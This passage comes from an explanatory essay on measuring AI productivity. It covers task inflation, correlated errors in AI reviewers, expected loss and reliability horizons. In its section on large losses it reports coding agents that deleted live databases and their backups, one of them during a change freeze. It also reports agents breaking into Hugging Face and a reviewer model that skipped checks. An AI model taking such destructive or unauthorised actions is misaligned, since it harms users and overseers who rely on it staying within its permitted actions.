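Occasional long repairs can also delay other tasks. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the queue. Suppose tasks reach one person at random, one every five working hours on average, and each takes exactly four hours by hand. A new task then waits eight hours on average before the person starts it. With AI, each task needs an hour and a half of instructing and checking, but one in ten also needs a 20-hour repair. The average falls to three and a half hours per task, yet by their formula the average wait doubles to 16 hours. Net hours saved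 would be positive even though customers would wait longer on average.

### Can AI do the checking?

One reply is that AI can check its own work. A reader commenting on One Useful Thing argues that AI should do the first evaluation because its effort is now free. Automatic tests are also cheap to run. If an AI reviewer replaced the team's human checks and caught 15 of the 20 failures, the recorded saving would be 290 hours, assuming no false alarms. That is 100 hours more than when human checkers also missed five.

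In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of people who used AI for review said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't use it, perhaps because people with too many reviews are the most likely to try it.

Making review easier can also create more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers of open-source projects who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster, while those from automated accounts, mostly simple bots rather than AI agents, merged more slowly. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, so some may have adopted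 it because their projects were growing.

The larger problem is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI it is checking. If both misread an ambiguous contract in the same way, the reviewer will approve the result. Suppose shared errors like this cause the team's AI reviewer to catch only 5 of the 20 failures. Staff then redo fewer tasks, so the recorded saving rises from 290 hours to 330 even though 15 bad results have been passed on.

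*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Using a reviewer model from another developer may therefore help, but it may still miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between judges of different kinds and from different vendors, and using each vendor's more expensive model did not remove them. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same claims, and 13.3% of the false ones were accepted by both. The overlap may be greater when one model judges what another has written.

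AI reviewers can also skip checks, as people do. Lijo gave an AI reviewer 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the instructions stated the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they stated a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing for 29 of the briefs, and 22.5% of the final versions contained a wrong figure. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. The experiment used only one model as reviewer, but it shows that a capable reviewer can miss errors simply because it was told the work was more accurate than it was.

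Automatic tests avoid this problem because they run in full every time. But if the same agent writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the request. Even code that passes good tests may be unusable.

The team can estimate how many failures its AI reviewer misses by having a person check 30 of the accepted results, chosen at random. The sample should contain about two failures if 5 got past the reviewer, and about five if 15 did. At an hour each, these checks would reduce the recorded 290 hours to 260, before any further repairs. Even if all 30 results were sound, the team could rule out only an error rate above about 10%.

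## When AI changes which tasks get done

The calculation that reduced the team's 400 hours to 170 credits every finished task with the four hours it would have taken by hand. That is fair for a monthly report that someone had to write anyway, but it overstates the savings from a dashboard that someone requested only because the agent could build it, since nobody was going to spend four hours on it. Such task inflation can raise the hours saved that a team reports, even if it gains very little.

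### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026, METR defined three measures of how much AI raises productivity. Old tasks are what a person would do on a typical day if AI were not available. New tasks are what the same person does when AI is available, including any they still do without using it.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
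- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. This is the speed uplift, T₀ / T₁, that Deng estimated from transcripts.
- Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce without it in the same time.

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of task, they now write four documents and eight pull requests.

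uplift on old tasks = (4 + 4) / (4 + 2) = 8 / 6 = 1.33, or +33%

uplift on new tasks = (4 + 8) / (4 + 4) = 12 / 8 = 1.5, or +50%

The uplift in value lies between these two figures, 1.33 and 1.5. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix of work and done 1.33 times as much of it. The engineer would choose a different mix only if it were worth more, so the uplift is at least 1.33. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds as much of the new mix but chose four of each instead, which must have been worth at least as much. The uplift is therefore at most 1.5.

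The exact increase in value depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which makes a balanced output worth more than a lopsided one. Value then rises 41%, from 4 to 5.66.

In a more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four of each, and the three measures move much further apart:

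| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second case, timing the engineer's current work would correctly show that it would take three times as long without AI, but this would not mean that the engineer had become three times as productive.

Economists face this problem when they measure the cost of living, because the result depends on whether they price the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ranking, assuming that people divide their time to produce the most value and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

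Real people may not meet these conditions. METR points out that people choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, and the developers in its first trial were badly wrong about that. Suppose the engineer in the first case wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents, and switches to six documents and four pull requests. The uplift on new tasks is then 10 / 8, or 1.25, below the 1.33 on old tasks, and value rises by only 22%. The order can also reverse if people use AI on unsuitable tasks to learn, or if employers reward the wrong things. There is also no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks.

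### Tasks done only because they are cheap

METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from a draft by Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac, a luxury car, cost the same as a Toyota. A Toyota driver who switches gets a better car but doesn't save the difference in price, because they would not have paid it.

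Cunningham gives the example of a researcher who spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. The researcher seems to fit 16 hours of work into an eight-hour day, but wasn't doing these reviews before. If time was the only obstacle, a day's reviews are worth more than five minutes of the researcher's time and less than eight hours. An estimate of hours saved uses the top of that range.

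Sometimes the range can be narrowed. A co-author of *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had already made the work much faster, but not fast enough to be worth the effort. So an app was worth less to its maker than the time it took with those tools, and far less than the months it might take by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill show that the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. They suggest this partly explains why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

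Suppose 40 of the team's 100 tasks are of this kind, and the team would have spent at most an hour on each by hand. The 20 failures are spread evenly, so 12 fall among the 60 tasks the team needed and 8 among the 40 optional ones. Staff redo the 12 needed tasks and drop the others.

| Hours | 60 needed tasks | 40 optional tasks | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the results | 240 | 32 | 272 |
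| Instructing | −30 | −20 | −50 |
| Checking | −60 | −40 | −100 |
| Redoing | −48 | 0 | −48 |
| Net | 102 | −28 | 74 |

The net saving falls from 170 hours to 74. The team would have gained more by skipping the optional tasks, because each takes 1.5 hours of someone's time and produces an average of 0.8 hours of value. At an 80% success rate, a successful one would have to be worth about 1.9 hours for the team to break even.

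People might choose such tasks anyway because they consider only the half-hour of instructing when they start, and 0.8 hours looks like a good return on that. If the optional results needed no checking and a wrong dashboard did no harm, it would be a good return, and the 40 tasks would gain a net 12 hours.

The team's figures also show how poor choices break METR's ranking. For the 60 needed tasks, the uplift is 240 / 138, or 1.74. For all the tasks the team finished, it is 368 / 198, or 1.86. If the team could otherwise have filled the 198 hours with work worth its time, the uplift in value is only 272 / 198, or 1.37.

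The value of one hour per optional task is a guess, but the team can test it. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding an artificial obstacle, such as five minutes of CAPTCHAs. If staff stop requesting dashboards when each request takes five minutes longer, the dashboards were worth little more than the effort they already took.

### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

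The same problem affects estimates of how much AI could add to national output. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude read 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service and guess how long each piece of work would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it. By these guesses, the work would take about an hour and a half on average without AI, and AI reduced that time by about 80%. Tamkin and McCrory calculate that annual growth in US labour productivity would be 1.8 percentage points higher if the whole economy adopted systems like these over ten years.

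METR condenses the calculation into one line. The tasks for which people regularly use Claude account for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and cutting their time by 80% makes them five times as fast:

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR rounds this to a gain of roughly 17%, or about the 1.8 points a year over ten years. The logarithm comes from assuming that people keep spending 11% of their time on these tasks and do more of them as the tasks get faster. Each 1% increase in speed then adds about 0.11% to output, and adding up these gains until the tasks are five times as fast gives 0.11 × ln 5.

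This assumption matters a great deal when the speed-up is large. Cunningham's draft works out the gain in output when AI makes 10% of a person's work five times as fast:

| How people respond to the faster tasks | 10% is the share of time before AI | 10% is the share of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| They need all tasks in fixed proportions | 8.7% | 40% |
| They keep the share of time constant | 17.5% | 17.5% |
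| They shift time towards the faster tasks (elasticity of substitution of 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

If people readily shift towards tasks that AI speeds up, data on how they spend their time now make AI's benefit look larger than it is. Tamkin and McCrory took their time shares from O\*NET, which describes jobs largely as they were before AI, so METR would normally expect their estimate to be too low.

METR nevertheless thinks this estimate is probably too high, because each O\*NET task covers many different pieces of work. One task, for example, includes translating legal documents, scientific works and news reports. Claude may be five times as fast as a person at translating a paragraph into French, but not at translating a contract whose wording the client wants to discuss. People can do more of the quick translations while spending about the same total time on translation. The fivefold speed-up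 then applies to the work they now bring to Claude, but to only part of the work they did before. If it applied to half the old work in each category, the gain would be 0.055 × ln 5, or about 9%. METR notes that, in principle, a very high speed-up on the observed conversations could come with almost no gain in value.

Users' choice of which tasks to bring to the AI raises the estimate further, as it does with METR's transcripts. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this and note that their method also leaves out time spent checking and improving the results after the conversation ends.

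Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026, using a million conversations, and again got 1.8 points a year. Anthropic chose the cutoff for excluding rare tasks to reproduce the earlier result, so the match is not independent confirmation. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points. Multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate on it lowered the estimate to 1.2 points, or 1.0 for requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

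Without that correction, the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points if the slowest tasks in a job hold up the rest, and 2.2 to 2.6 if workers can easily specialise in what AI speeds up. But these versions assume the same speed-up for all the work within an O\*NET task, so METR's main objection still applies. The 1.8 points are best read as the result of one set of assumptions about which work people would have done.

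### What technical workers report

METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. For speed, METR asked how much longer their current tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. The three questions about value had medians between 1.4 and 2 times. In one, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of them without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

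At a speed uplift of 3, the work done in a 40-hour week would have taken 120 hours without AI, an apparent saving of 80 hours. At a value uplift of 1.4 to 2, the same week is worth 56 to 80 hours of work without AI, a gain of 16 to 40 hours. An organisation that asked such workers only about speed could report a saving at least twice as large as its gain in value.

METR was surprised that the gap wasn't even larger. An academic might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up anything else, the speed uplift for the whole week is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even though the website may add almost nothing to the academic's research.

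These numbers are rough, as METR acknowledges. It recruited people through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey. METR paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each. It also examined seven people who had answered at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. It could see the resulting work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

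The respondents' memories may also be unreliable. The median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, around when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The two studies covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. The survey is better evidence that the speed uplift exceeds the value uplift than of the size of either.

### Does AI add work in practice?

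Reports of extra work are most common at technology companies. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This work included data dashboards, documentation, and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. In Claude Code logs, 8.6% of tasks involved fixing minor annoyances that people usually put off. For most kinds of work, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing much more.

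This is a company's study of its own product, based largely on its employees' guesses. But the share of extra work was even higher, 44%, in the small sample of code submissions from METR's transcripts, so the 40% in the team's example is plausible for heavy users of coding agents.

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how such work accumulates. Ye observed a technology company with 200 employees for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Counts, she describes people taking on work that used to belong to colleagues, sending prompts at lunch or in the evening, and running several AI processes at once. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the researchers' article saying that people also returned to long-deferred tasks that AI could handle in the background. Often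 nobody had asked them to do more. Ye worries that employers come to expect the extra output, which pushes people to take on still more. The study shows how this happens at one company, but it has no comparison group and can't establish how common the pattern is.

Computer logs suggest that heavy AI users also work longer. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, analysed activity from more than 9,100 people between April and September 2026. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* that people who did not use AI were active for 7.6 hours a day, and heavy users for 8.4 to 9.1. People with too much to do have more reason to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI lengthened their days. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar association in American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, where people in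 occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Those diaries end before coding agents were in wide use.

Any claim about productivity has to account for longer working days. If someone produces 1.4 times as much value but works 9.1 hours a day instead of 7.6, value per hour rises by only 17%.

Outside technology companies, the evidence for extra tasks is weaker. In the Danish study, about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted AI (*From Exposure to Adoption*, 2026). The same paper describes an experiment in which access to Microsoft's Copilot reduced the time people spent on email but didn't change the number or mix of their tasks. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in March 2025. Among those who used AI, 79% said it had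 made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what was expected of them.

Some workers take the saved time for themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers and found that AI had cut users' working time by 3.8%. The correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. Errors in workers' estimates would also weaken the correlation, so some increase in output is still possible. But the Danish users mostly said they put the time into other work, so how workers use saved time probably varies between workplaces.

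A likely reason these studies differ from the ones from technology companies is how much time AI saved on each task. An agent that builds a working program in an hour can make a new project worthwhile, while saving a few minutes on an email doesn't. If so, task inflation should spread as more occupations start using agents. It will also make trials harder to interpret, as in METR's second trial, which measured neither the old mix of tasks nor the new one because developers withheld some tasks.

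### When new work is worth more than the hours it replaces

For a task nobody did before AI, the time it would take by hand is an upper limit on its value only if people skipped it because it took too long. The limit doesn't apply if they lacked the skill, faced a deadline, or didn't know the work would be valuable.

Anthropic interviewed an engineer who normally works on the parts of software that users don't see. The engineer used Claude to build a complex user interface that they could not have built alone, so no estimate of their own hours would capture what it was worth. Deadlines have a similar effect. If a bid for a contract is due tomorrow and would take two weeks to write without AI, the company can bid only by using it. The bid may replace 80 hours of work and win a contract worth thousands.

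Exploratory work is harder to value because most of it produces nothing useful. Another Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. Nine of ten approaches might be worthless, and someone who judged them individually could dismiss them all as Cadillac tasks. But if the tenth solves a problem that had blocked the project for months, running all ten was well worth it.

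The largest gains may come from changing how an organisation works. Tamkin and McCrory note that electrification, computing and the internet transformed productivity when companies reorganised production around them, and that speeding up old tasks contributed much less. A company that can build a prototype during a meeting may no longer need weeks of written specifications and reviews. Measuring uplift on the old tasks would miss most of that benefit. Speed can therefore understate value, though METR's survey suggests that it more often overstates value at present.

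A single valuable result could outweigh all the others. If one of the successful optional tasks were worth 97 hours instead of one, the net saving would go from 74 hours back to 170. To look for such a result, the team could review the 32 successful optional results after three months and ask who still uses each one and what they would have done without it. Multiplying a count of tasks by an average would not identify a result like this.

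## Weighing errors by the damage they do

How long a task takes a person has little to do with how much damage a mistake in it can cause. Typing a command that deletes a company's database takes a few seconds, while a market report can take a month to write and harm nobody even if half of it is wrong. A total of hours saved weights every task by its length, so it gives the deletion almost no weight.

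### Expected loss

Expected loss replaces that weighting with one based on damage:

expected loss per task = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + … + pₙ × cₙ

Each term in the sum covers one kind of error. The probability p is the chance that the error happens on a given task and gets past any checks. The damage c is all the harm that results, including repairs, lost business and harm to people outside the organisation. The sum excludes errors that staff catch, because net hours already include the time spent fixing them. All the damage has to be measured in the same unit, which is easy for repair time and much harder for a patient's injury.

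The team that reported 400 hours saved recorded a net saving of 190 hours in the month when its checks missed five failures. Suppose four of these are small, such as a broken link, and colleagues fix each in two hours. The fifth is a script that overwrites customer addresses, and reconstructing them takes 300 hours. Fixing all five takes 308 hours, so the team actually lost 118 hours that month (190 − 308 = −118). The 308 hours include making the five results usable, so the hours already credited for those results don't need to be subtracted.

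The small errors are four times as common as the large one, but they add only 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 hours per task to the expected loss, while the large one adds 0.01 × 300 = 3 hours. If the small errors stay at this level, the agent saves time overall only if the large error happens less often than about once in 165 tasks.

One large error in one month is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. If the true rate is one in 100 tasks, 37% of months will pass without a large error, and the team will see a saving of about 180 hours in each of them. A manager who tried the agent for one of those months could easily approve it based on that result.

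### How reliable an agent has to be

The same reasoning gives the success rate at which a team can delegate a task without checking the result. In the earlier break-even formula (H for the time by hand, I for instructing, p for the success rate), the checking time drops out and L, the average damage from a failure that nobody catches, comes in. The expected gain is p × H − I − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only if p is greater than (I + L) / (H + L). For a four-hour task with half an hour of instructing, this gives:

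| Damage from an uncaught failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 42% |
| 20 hours | 85% |
| 100 hours | 97% |
| 300 hours | 98.8% |
| 3,000 hours | 99.9% |

A 50% horizon of four hours therefore can't justify delegating four-hour tasks in general, since it would be enough only for the first row. METR warns against this use of its figures. Its 98% threshold for work that is hard to verify corresponds here to damage of about 170 hours.

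A horizon at 99% success would be more useful for such work, but nobody has measured one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of the horizon paper, reports that its data were too limited to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of 300 tasks, and a less varied set might include none of the tasks it would fail in actual use. METR's version 1.1 list has 228 tasks across all lengths.

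The scoring would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken or wrongly scored, even a flawless agent could not score above 98%. METR points out that every model's 99% horizon would then be zero. This would make the 99% horizon meaningless, even though the same defects would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Without such measurements, any 99% horizon has to come from a theory about how success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is then the agent's half-life:

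probability of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If T₅₀ is the horizon at a 50% success rate, the horizon at any other rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5). At 99%, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.0145, so a four-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to 3.5 minutes. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten, leaving roughly 20 seconds at 99.9%.

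Ord also calculated how long users would have to wait for 99% reliability. A factor of 70 is about six doublings, so with a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the 3.6-month doubling time of November 2026, the wait would be just under two years.

One would expect a constant failure rate if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them ruined the whole. This model assumes that agents don't notice mistakes and recover from them. Ord took its good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents of the time were bad at doing so.

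The fit was not perfect, however. The theory implies that an 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the horizon paper found it to be between a quarter and a sixth. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which under the theory would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

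In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis of METR's data that uses a Weibull curve, which replaces t / T₅₀ in the formula with (t / T₅₀)^k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

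Three curves with the same four-hour horizon at 50% give very different answers elsewhere:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.1% |
| METR's logistic curve, b = 0.6 | 48 minutes | 71 seconds | 12% |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 6% |

The constant rate underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones, so 3.5 minutes is probably too high. The other two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons can differ by a factor of 20, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". Still, even the highest estimate in the table is only minutes, so a four-hour horizon doesn't justify giving AI four-hour jobs in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

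*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a success curve, even one with k below 1, cannot show that agents become safer the further they get into a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Agents would complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Someone who treated all tasks as alike would conclude that the risk of failure falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it never changes within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

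Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks differ. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, the results for several leading models suggested that the risk rises during a task. In the version 1.1 data, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. It also depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own.

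Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found it failed. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model showed the same effect. Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The results show that a long job can be riskier than a series of short ones even before any mistakes accumulate, although these were not agent tasks.

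None of these curves accounts for how much damage an error does. A run that deletes the customer's files counts as one failure, the same as a run that stops with an error message. A run can also count as a success because the agent completed its task, even if the agent damaged something the scoring program doesn't check.

### Large losses from ordinary work

On February 26, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live system behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) is the owner's account. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had that website share infrastructure with the course platform, against the agent's advice.

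Terraform, the tool that sets up and removes the infrastructure, keeps a file listing what already exists. Grigorev had left this file on an old computer, so the agent began building everything a second time. He stopped it, told it to delete only the duplicates, and copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which put the live system on Terraform's list, and then ran the command that destroys everything listed.

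The deletion removed two and a half years of students' work, including a table with 1.9 million rows, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev accepts blame for letting the agent run such commands without review and for never fully testing the backups.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database in a similar way in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data and the backups with a single request, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of the cloud provider, Railway. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and found a key on the user's machine that gave access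 to the whole account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered all the data and added the same delay to the interface.

An unclear instruction played less of a role in an earlier case. According to Fortune (2025), which relied on the user's posts, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Agents can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

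Each of these deletions would take a person a few seconds. Nobody has counted the comparable jobs that went well, so these cases can't show how often agents cause such losses, but they do show that the damage from an error depends heavily on what surrounds the agent. Railway's 48-hour delay turns a possible loss of the business into a short interruption, though it doesn't make a mistaken deletion less likely. If a similar delay let the team with the overwritten addresses restore them in 10 hours instead of 300, its balance for the month would rise from −118 hours to +172, even if the agent were no more reliable.

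### What studies find when they grade errors by severity

Medicine has the most developed methods for grading errors by harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 real cases in which general physicians had asked specialists for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Following a single AI system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

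More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. *IatroBench* (2026), which scores harm from omissions and harm from wrong recommendations separately, found the same imbalance in all six models it tested. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average scores for wrong recommendations were no higher than 0.61. The grader and the model with the lowest omission score were both versions of Claude Opus, so the ranking of the models deserves less confidence than the overall pattern. Omissions are a particular problem for measures of time saved, because an answer that leaves out an urgent test is quicker to read than one that includes it.

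A high error count does not necessarily mean much harm. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* evaluated AI systems that write notes from bedside conversations. One version made about 32 errors per case, of which 0.2 could have caused moderate harm and none could have caused severe or fatal harm. That phase of the study had only five cases, too few to reliably detect a severe error that occurs in one case out of a hundred.

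Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, compared AI directly with doctors. Two models wrote ward round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning, and three senior physicians graded them alongside the records that doctors had written, without knowing which were which:

| | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score (out of 25) | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
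| Errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Average harm score per error (0 to 7) | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Records with potential for permanent harm or worse | 8 | 5 | 2 |

DeepSeek had the highest average quality but also the most records with potential for serious harm. A hospital that chose by average quality would have picked the system that did worst on serious errors. There were few enough serious cases that chance could explain the difference, so the study is more useful for illustrating how the two measures can diverge than for showing that doctors are safer.

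Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study whose results were more favourable to AI. In the study, 101 physicians handled six cases each, some with conventional resources and some with access to GPT-5.4. The scoring counted severe errors most, and physicians scored better with AI. Physicians using AI still scored worse than many AI systems working alone, partly because they often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. In this setting, a physician who overrode the AI could increase the expected loss.

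These studies grade potential harm, which is only part of the formula. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, asked physicians how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. To calculate expected loss, a hospital would also need to know how often its staff fail to correct such errors and how often an uncorrected one injures a patient.

### People make costly errors too

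People also delete databases and miss diagnoses. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup for the loss of a reality show's edited footage, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). Reports in October 2026 had blamed an AI agent, which TV4 denied, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The whole season had to be edited again, which delayed the premiere until 2027. By that measure, the mistake did more lasting damage than the agents did at DataTalks.Club or PocketOS.

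The reply is correct, and it can change the result for the team. The balance of −118 hours holds only if staff working by hand would never make a costly mistake. If they would make a 300-hour error once in 200 tasks, their errors would lose an expected 150 hours a month, and the agent's balance becomes +32 hours. If they would make one only once in 1,000 tasks, the balance is −88 hours. The agent comes out ahead if staff make such errors more often than about once in 250 tasks, a rate the team can try to estimate from its own records.

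Comparing averages is still not enough, because very different patterns of loss can have the same average:

| Pattern | Average loss per task | Months of 100 tasks with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every task loses 3 hours | 3 hours | None |
| One task in 100 loses 300 hours | 3 hours | 37% |
| One task in 10,000 loses 30,000 hours | 3 hours | 99% |

A small firm would notice the first pattern immediately and could tolerate it. The third pattern could ruin the firm, since 30,000 hours is about 15 years of work for one person. The firm would probably never see it in a trial, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole distribution of losses with and without the agent.

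Agents may cause more extreme losses than people do. Copies of one model can make the same mistake on hundreds of tasks before anyone notices, whereas a group of employees would probably make different ones. Abdelwahab argues that people tend to stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, while agents tend to carry on and can make matters worse. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent for a deletion that its own software carried out, but Grigorev's account also describes an agent that switched to a more destructive command when its first method stopped working. But Grigorev's agent also gave sound advice to keep the two systems apart, and a person overruled it.

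A team that does twice as many tasks can also expect twice the losses, even if the agent is as careful as a person on each task. At one 300-hour error per 100 tasks, each optional dashboard has an expected loss of three hours, far more than its assumed average value of 0.8 hours.

The team could record the hours lost to each of its incidents from the past few years, then do the same for incidents in work done with the agent. This would give a reasonable comparison for errors that happen every few months. For rarer errors, the team would learn more by listing everything the agent's access allows it to delete, send or pay for, and estimating how long each action would take to undo.

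## When people lose the skills that AI replaces

The team's net saving depends on its staff still being able to catch the agent's failures and redo the work by hand. With deskilling, experts who stop practising can forget how to do the work, and beginners who start out with AI may never learn. People can also lose, or never gain, the ability to judge whether the AI's output is right. Some keep that judgement even as their other skills decline, as when an editor who has become a slow writer can still recognise a bad paragraph.

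A monthly count of hours saved records none of these losses. It covers the tasks people did with AI, while a lost skill shows up only when someone has to work without AI or catch its mistakes, perhaps years later. If a senior and a junior both accept the same good draft, each adds four hours to the total, even if only the senior could have written it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same gap in AI usage data generally, which shows people applying skills they already have but not whether anyone is forming new ones.

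### How lost skill raises the recorded saving

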